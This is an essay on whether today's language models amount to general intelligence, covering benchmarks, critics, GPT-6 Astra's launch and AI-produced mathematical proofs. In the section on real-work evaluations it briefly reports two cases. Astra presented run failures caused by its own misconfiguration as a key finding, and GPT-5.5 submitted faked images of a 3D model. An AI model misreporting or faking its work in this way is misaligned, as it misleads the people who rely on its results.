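To train Gato, DeepMind had to gather recorded examples of 604 tasks. Language models became much broader than Gato without anyone listing tasks for them to learn. Their builders trained them to predict the next word of ordinary text, which looked like a narrow skill, and found that they had also learned to translate, summarize and answer questions.

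### What predicting a word involves

In 1951 Claude Shannon studied how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a passage. He estimated that once a reader has seen about 100 letters, each new one carries roughly one bit of information, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. Readers guess well because they know a lot about English and the world.

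For decades, engineers used word predictors as parts of larger systems. A speech recognizer, for example, needed one to choose between "ice cream" and "I scream". Hardly anyone saw these predictors as a route to general intelligence, but Marcus Hutter was an exception. In 2006, he offered a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and Hutter thought doing either well enough would take intelligence.

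A modern language model reads part of a passage and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over a vast amount of text.

Many abilities reduce a language model's penalty for poor predictions during training. A model that can add will better predict what follows "17 + 25 =", and one that can follow a plot will better predict what follows "the murderer was" at the end of a detective story. The training includes no separate task for addition or for following plots.

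In their 2019 paper on GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks that people demonstrate in text, because this would help it predict the text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and trained on about 8 million web pages. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article, since people on the web often write that before a short version. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But GPT-2 answered questions about a passage at least as well as three of four earlier systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples of that task.

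GPT-3, released in 2020, was over 100 times larger than GPT-2. A user could put a few worked examples in its input, and it would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Tested this way, it got nearly every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. This shows that it had not simply memorized the answers, but its failures with longer numbers show that it had not fully learned addition.

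Present models get a lot of further training after learning to predict the next word. OpenAI started with a version of GPT-3, had people write good responses to instructions and rank the model's own responses, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Companies later added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and tools such as web browsers. Next-word prediction supplied much of a 2026 model's breadth, but some of what the model can do comes from this later training and these tools.

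Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People's broader abilities don't depend on language in this way, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in language models. This is plausible, because the models learned their reasoning from text.

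People who called next-word prediction narrow before 2019 described the training task correctly but underestimated how general the abilities learned from it would be. This is the clearest case in the history of AI of something judged narrow later being judged general. The changed judgment applies to the method, since the small word predictors of earlier decades were narrow.

### "Sparks" and "already here"

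In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on months of work with an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that one could reasonably view the model as an early, still incomplete AGI.

In the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft researchers tried to invent tasks that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. They asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. They also asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram, although this version had been trained only on text.

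"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported failures. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92, and it got only 58% of 100 similar single-digit problems right. When told to write out the steps, it got every problem right, even with numbers up to 40.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" has the weaknesses of the old demonstrations. The researchers chose the questions and judged many of the answers themselves, as they acknowledged, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because Microsoft and OpenAI had not released that version of GPT-4. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI. Unlike SHRDLU, however, GPT-4 soon reached the public, in a version similar to the one tested, and millions of people tried it on their own questions. They found plenty of mistakes, but also found that it would attempt nearly anything they could put into words.

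That October, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They pointed to the range of topics, tasks and languages that the models of the time could handle, and to the models' ability to follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though any phone outperforms it. Their claim was about breadth, and they conceded that the models had many flaws. Anyone who thinks AGI must also match people's level of ability can accept most of their evidence and still deny that these models were AGI.

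### The octopus and other objections

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually cuts in, pretending to be one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

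Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and its replies were useless. GPT-2 also did badly at completing "three plus five equals". GPT-3 could do such sums the same year, and present models give sensible advice about bears. In their thought experiment, Bender and Koller underestimated how much a system can learn by reading a large part of the internet instead of two people's messages. Bender could answer that the models still don't know what a bear is. But that is close to Searle's question about understanding, and a system could be general without understanding.

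*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) criticizes ChatGPT partly for its narrowness, describing it as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. This describes the form of ChatGPT's output but gives little indication of how many tasks it can do. Someone who answers letters for a living also chooses one word after another, but the job takes more than one skill.

Their political objection is stronger. They argue that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning, that companies define it to suit their business arrangements, and that promises about it help justify public spending and weaker regulation. These claims could all be true no matter how broad the models' abilities are, and they are a good reason to ask for a definition whenever an executive announces AGI.

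Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is about accumulating errors. Suppose each word has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n words is still correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, LeCun's formula gives a 100-word answer a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-word answer a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models now go back and check their work, and they write long proofs that pass computer verification, which would be practically impossible if the formula described them.

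LeCun's other main argument is that text alone leaves out most of what a child learns about objects and movement. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, that makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large model. The comparison is crude, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive and children born blind also learn to reason. But it makes sense to doubt that a system is general if all the evidence comes from tasks on a screen.

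Douglas Hofstadter was once a sceptic. In 2022 he reported that he had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and got the answer October 2016. He called the model "cluelessly clueless". In his 2023 interview he said he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now thought they might become more intelligent than people very soon. He had never believed that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

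He did not say the models were already there, because he thought they still made too many mistakes. His change of mind shows how poorly their progress fit a carefully worked-out theory of intelligence. It is weaker evidence about how general the models were, and he had also been wrong about chess.

### A machine passes the Turing test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test in roughly the form Turing described. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were students and paid online volunteers. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would pick the machine as the person about half the time.

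| System | Share of tests in which judges picked it as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges took it, rather than the real person, for the human almost three times out of four.

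Scientific American noted that this barely made the news, and took the lack of coverage as a sign of moving goalposts. The table suggests a better reason for dropping the test, which is that passing for human in a short chat has little to do with how many things a machine can do. GPT-4o can write code, translate and explain chemistry, while ELIZA can do none of these, yet the two did about equally well. GPT-4.5's result doubled when the researchers told it to act like a shy young person, though this did not make it any more capable.

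Some researchers took the result seriously. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the same university argued in a *Nature* comment that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They said a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, able to do everything, similar to a human or better than all humans. This is a fair point against many objections, since no person is perfect or able to do everything. But it doesn't settle how much a system may lack and still count as generally intelligent, and the Turing test is one of the weaker parts of their case.

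### Three versions of ARC in two years

François Chollet's ARC puzzles, which test whether a solver can work out unfamiliar rules, lasted longer than most tests. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The second version came out in March 2025, and that year's contest winner reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers results released on 4 December, reports that the next winner scored 91.25%.

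High scores on the second version are not strong evidence of generality by themselves. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million weights, about a twentieth the size of GPT-2, scored almost 36% on one set of that version's puzzles after being trained from scratch. If a model that small can score that well, narrow methods work on part of the test, much as they did on chess.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goals. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took when they first saw the game. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

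At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Scores then rose quickly, and differed greatly between two harnesses:

| Date | System | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
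| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The dispute over harnesses began in July. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning between steps and had the model summarize old material when its input grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, replied that it used the same set-up for every company to keep the scores comparable.

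ARC Prize now reports results from two kinds of test harness. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% with the other.

The higher figure seems the fairer measure of what Astra can do in these games, because a person playing them can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the harness adds no knowledge of any game. The lower figure is better for comparing companies' models, and it shows that Astra does much worse when it has to decide what to write down for itself.

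Some other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues built one in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. They reported a score of 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. But they reran games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result, which raises the total.

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The result also partly addresses the old complaint that ARC scores ignored efficiency. But the comparison counts only actions taken during the game, not what Astra read and practised in training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet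 first.

ARC Prize called the result a major advance but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard in response to the result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

Chollet has said that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Faisal reports that the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will test whether systems can create new ideas. This version may be harder to defend, because it will continue the series only if ordinary people find its tasks easy. Otherwise it will measure a high level of ability rather than human breadth.

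### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with those words. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

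Brockman's colleagues had been less sure. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that about a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had not quite reached AGI, though he expected that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put progress at 80%. Huxiu argues that such disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would dispute real AGI. That doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently can disagree indefinitely about a system whose abilities they all know.

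Three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), his post said Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, while an earlier, deleted version had said 300,000. His statement is poor evidence about Astra because he sells the chips and because he had already announced AGI in March, more than five months before Astra came out, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*.

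Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic descriptions of the games it played, since he had long argued that AI needs them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had got early access to Astra and sceptics had not. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stated in footnotes that it had edited its demonstrations, in one case cutting almost three minutes to 15 seconds.

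The consultancy Forrester sided with Brockman, with reservations. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It points out that he had helped write the definition of AGI based on ten mental abilities, then switched to ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

Forrester has the order of events wrong. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made the bet in December 2024, ten months before that definition appeared and long before Astra. But Forrester is right about the tasks, which include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any human can do these things, so failing the tasks would be weak evidence against AGI, even though passing eight of the ten would be excellent evidence for it.

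### Tests nobody gave Astra

The AGI Society, which represents the research community that Goertzel and others founded, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. Brockman had praised Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a definite test, in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

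Astra had results in mathematics, programming, cybersecurity, science and the use of ordinary software. Some were nearly perfect, such as 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but others were lower, such as 41.4% on a test of automating work. AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. AGI Society also wrote that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions.

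Some of the proposals it lists go far beyond tasks on a screen. In the coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the robot student test, a machine has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of people's jobs a machine could do acceptably. These tests are expensive and slow, and the coffee test would measure a robot's physical abilities as well as its intelligence. But they require the kind of breadth that LeCun thinks text can't provide.

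The comparison also shows the risk of crediting one system with another's work. In the same days, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to check it. Someone who adds up a company's achievements can easily imagine a single machine that does them all, which is the mistake Bender described with protein folding and chess.

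OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, also went largely untested when GPT-6 Astra launched. OpenAI has a benchmark of such work, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that the company had reported no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3.

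### What the label was worth in the contract

The AGI label mattered financially because a clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would end Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's new technology if OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. According to Huxiu, OpenAI insisted on the clause because AGI would be too important for one company to own. The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist.

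The companies later added a financial definition. Hanna and Bender cite a leaked agreement that tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. This is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with generality. A program that only chose advertisements could qualify if it made enough money. The definition would also exclude a capable general-purpose system that its owner gave away.

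The October 2025 revision of Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Huxiu reports that the companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process still stood, but removed the AGI trigger in April. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and the revenue-sharing arrangement to 2030, whether or not anyone announces AGI.

At the Astra briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission or a spiritual idea. Huxiu sensibly does not guess at the motive for the change to fixed dates, since companies have many reasons to prefer them. But the change made AGI much easier to claim. Before April, a panel of experts would have had to review a formal declaration and decide what "AGI" meant. In September,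 Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without such a review.

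## How a future historian might judge today's models

A historian writing in 2060 will know what came after GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Brockman was guessing at that historian's verdict when he said people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. We can do a little better than guess, because each cause of the earlier reversals suggests something to check in today's models.

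Two of the reasons earlier systems were judged narrow have mostly disappeared. GPS needed someone to turn each new type of task into states and operators, and DQN needed a new training run for each game. According to OpenAI, the same Astra model can fill in forms, plot scientific data, build a website and troubleshoot software from requests in ordinary words.

People still do some of the preparation for today's models. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) points out that when AI solved famous mathematical problems, people had supplied the problems and the history of earlier work on them. But a supervisor gives a doctoral student the same help, and the General Problem Solver (GPS) needed far more.

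### Does success on one task predict success on others?

People could infer almost nothing about Deep Blue's other abilities from its skill at chess. Today's models are different, because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

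Some of these correlations rest on very few models, and the models' ages distort them too. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, so a set that covers several years will produce high correlations almost regardless of what the tests measure. In this invented example, nine models are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| Generation | Ranks on test A | Ranks on test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest three models | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
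| Middle three | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Newest three | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each generation, the best model at test A is the worst at test B. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation for all nine is

1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 24) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.8

This is higher than Epoch AI's median, but it would badly mislead anyone choosing among the newest models.

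Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. That sum gave positive weights to tests as different as science questions, coding and games, and captured about half the variance. Models that fit a second, much weaker pattern were good at operating a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

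Two different explanations of the common factor would fit much the same benchmark scores. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

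Claude's pattern of abilities was slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A year later Claude was settling famous open problems, but that does not show whether the explanation is right, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics specifically.

If the contingent explanation is right, companies have made their models broad by training them on one skill at a time, as Chollet warned they could, and the models might still fail at a task they weren't trained for. A good test, which Epoch AI suggests, would be a benchmark for something unusual that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

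The leading models also have different strengths. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the progress since GPT-5.

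*General capability* objects that the index measures a tendency to do well on benchmarks rather than ability, partly because people design benchmarks around existing models. The *ADELE technical blog* doubts that a common factor can predict much about new tasks. It recommends a method that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, which starts from a moderate number of basic abilities chosen in advance. Researchers rate how much of each ability a question demands and use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. These predictions are closer to what a historian would want to know, because they can cover tasks the model hasn't tried.

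### Does performance survive outside the test?

SHRDLU's famous dialogue went well partly because Winograd had worked through it line by line. A language model can get similar preparation by accident if a test's questions and answers are in its training text.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues found strong signs that problems from a 2024 mathematics contest had leaked into training data, though the best models also did well on newer contests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original human-written fixes from memory.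 Leaks have inflated some scores, but they can't account for most of what the best models do.

Benchmarks themselves can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of four benchmarks Epoch AI had just graded, one passed and three were flawed.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and staff grade the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over. In the October 2026 round of 11 tasks and six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work.

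The November round tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. That gap is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting a common factor.

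In October Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and prefer their own work to better work by people. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that require judgment.

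The study covers one small employer, Epoch AI, whose staff were judging candidates for their own jobs. They removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. They disclosed the removal, which was sensible, but if a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always appear to fail the test.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according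 to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

Some of that rise came from a better harness, in which a second agent plays a demanding client and sends work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. When the testers tried AI judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

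Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on this index would not show that AI can do a whole job, because the projects are too well defined and self-contained. Most jobs include working out what needs doing.

Models do get better at useful work as their scores rise. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program for training models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The pilot covered only one task, however, and its result could be measured by timing the program. Models do best on tasks with such easily measured results.

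### Can a model keep learning after training?

Samuel's checkers program got better as it played. A released language model normally doesn't, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. It can learn a new game from what is in its input, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, but it starts the next session without what it learned unless the harness saves notes.

Developers could keep training a model on the new material it encounters, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions. After ordinary retraining, its score fell by 89%. When they changed only a small, carefully chosen part of the model's memory, it learned the new facts equally well, but its score fell by only 11%.

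The same year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then learn from them. Without the passage in front of it, the model then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

In 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a way to reduce forgetting. They showed a model a worked example, then trained that same model to respond the same way without the example. It learned several skills in a row without getting noticeably worse at the earlier ones. This is real progress, but a person learns much more in the first year of a job.

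It isn't obvious how much a model's inability to retain new learning should count against it. Henry Molaison, an American who could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, kept an above-average IQ, and people didn't think his intelligence had become narrow. But he could hardly have learned an unfamiliar profession. Companies compensate by releasing a new model every few months, with engineers choosing what to teach it. If general intelligence means handling unfamiliar tasks without being rebuilt, a strict historian could count each release as a rebuilding.

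### Is mathematics repeating the story of chess?

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For example, four points that form two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five such pairs. He conjectured that, for very large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that do better, a result with which Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) begins its survey of the year. Several other famous problems followed:

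| Month in 2026 | Result | System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | Internal OpenAI model |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture, about when certain equations can be reversed, is false | Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow | Internal OpenAI model, with Astra helping to check |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is true | Claude, working with Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge |
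| December | The invariant subspace problem has a counterexample | Internal Claude research model |

The last problem, the invariant subspace problem, is whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Turning a globe does this, since it moves almost every point but leaves the axis where it was. Anthropic's counterexample shows that the answer is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the formal proof from scratch and passing it through three separate proof checkers.

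Leaked answers can't explain these results, because nobody had the answers. Brute force can't explain all of them either. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao wrote in July that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, say that language models can now solve major open problems in many mathematical fields.

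People once made the mistake of inferring broad ability from skill at chess. With Fable 5, they can test for breadth directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the Jacobian counterexample came from a model the public could use, and anyone could ask the same model to translate a letter or plan a holiday. The internal models may be just as broad, but outsiders have seen little more than their proofs, and a proof alone can't show what else a model can do. For example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached the standard of a silver medallist at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although it could do nothing except mathematics.

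Mathematics also resembles chess, which should worry enthusiasts. *On chess and mathematics* (Haggstrom, 2026) finds the two strikingly similar because both centre on solving problems. Both also have a definite way to check solutions, which makes it easy to train a machine on them. New Savanna (2026) argues that AI does well at the "chess-like parts" of mathematics and coding but struggles to formulate the right questions. People then mistake its skill at solving problems for skill at formulating them.

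*AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) similarly divides mathematics into solving puzzles and generating ideas. Goedecke invents the "Goedecke set", every whole number whose digits add up to a prime, and asks why anyone would care about it. Anyone can define a new concept, but it may take years to find out whether it was worth defining. Nobody can yet say how many of the ideas in the 2026 proofs will be useful elsewhere. The Riemann proof shows the difficulty. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. No mathematician will read all of that, although a computer can check the proof.

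Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), written before the Riemann proof, sorts AI's results into counterexamples and known techniques applied where experts hadn't thought to apply them. This describes many of the results fairly, but it is less limiting than it sounds, because human mathematicians also spend much of their time applying known techniques, and choosing the right one takes knowledge of many fields. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 papers at once in October. Those papers cover a wider range of problems than any chess program had to handle.

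Companies hope that training models on mathematics will make them better at everything else. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad says people in industry see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon had similar hopes for chess. The companies' hope will prove justified if a later experiment shows that training on mathematics alone makes a model better at judging a business plan. But if a small program that can do only mathematics reproduces the results of 2026, people will probably come to think of solving open problems as they now think of playing chess.

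### The argument from past failures

Some sceptics see no need to examine the new models. They argue that AI researchers have repeatedly announced general intelligence and have always been wrong, so they are wrong now. Muehlhauser studied old forecasts partly because he kept meeting a version of this argument.

Under a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has failed n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, its chance of success next time is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If twenty earlier claims of general intelligence had failed, a new claim would have about a 5% chance of being right.

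But there weren't twenty cases, because hardly any of the early builders claimed that a working program was general, and the boldest forecasts were about machines nobody had built. If we count only people who said a working system already had general intelligence, perhaps two or three early cases remain, and for those the rule gives 20% to 25%. The forecasts also aren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those in the collection he examined came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

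The sample of past claims is also biased, because writers looking for hype collect failed promises and rarely list the people who said that a program could never beat the world chess champion, or that larger neural networks would be useless. If a general system ever appears, every earlier claim of generality will have failed, so sceptics could make the same argument from past failures the day before it appears.

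The rule's other condition, that nothing else is known, matters even more, and it is not met here because a great deal is known about how these systems differ. GPS handled only the kinds of task someone had prepared for it, while hundreds of millions of people have tried language models on tasks of their own choosing. Such differences are better evidence than the track record.

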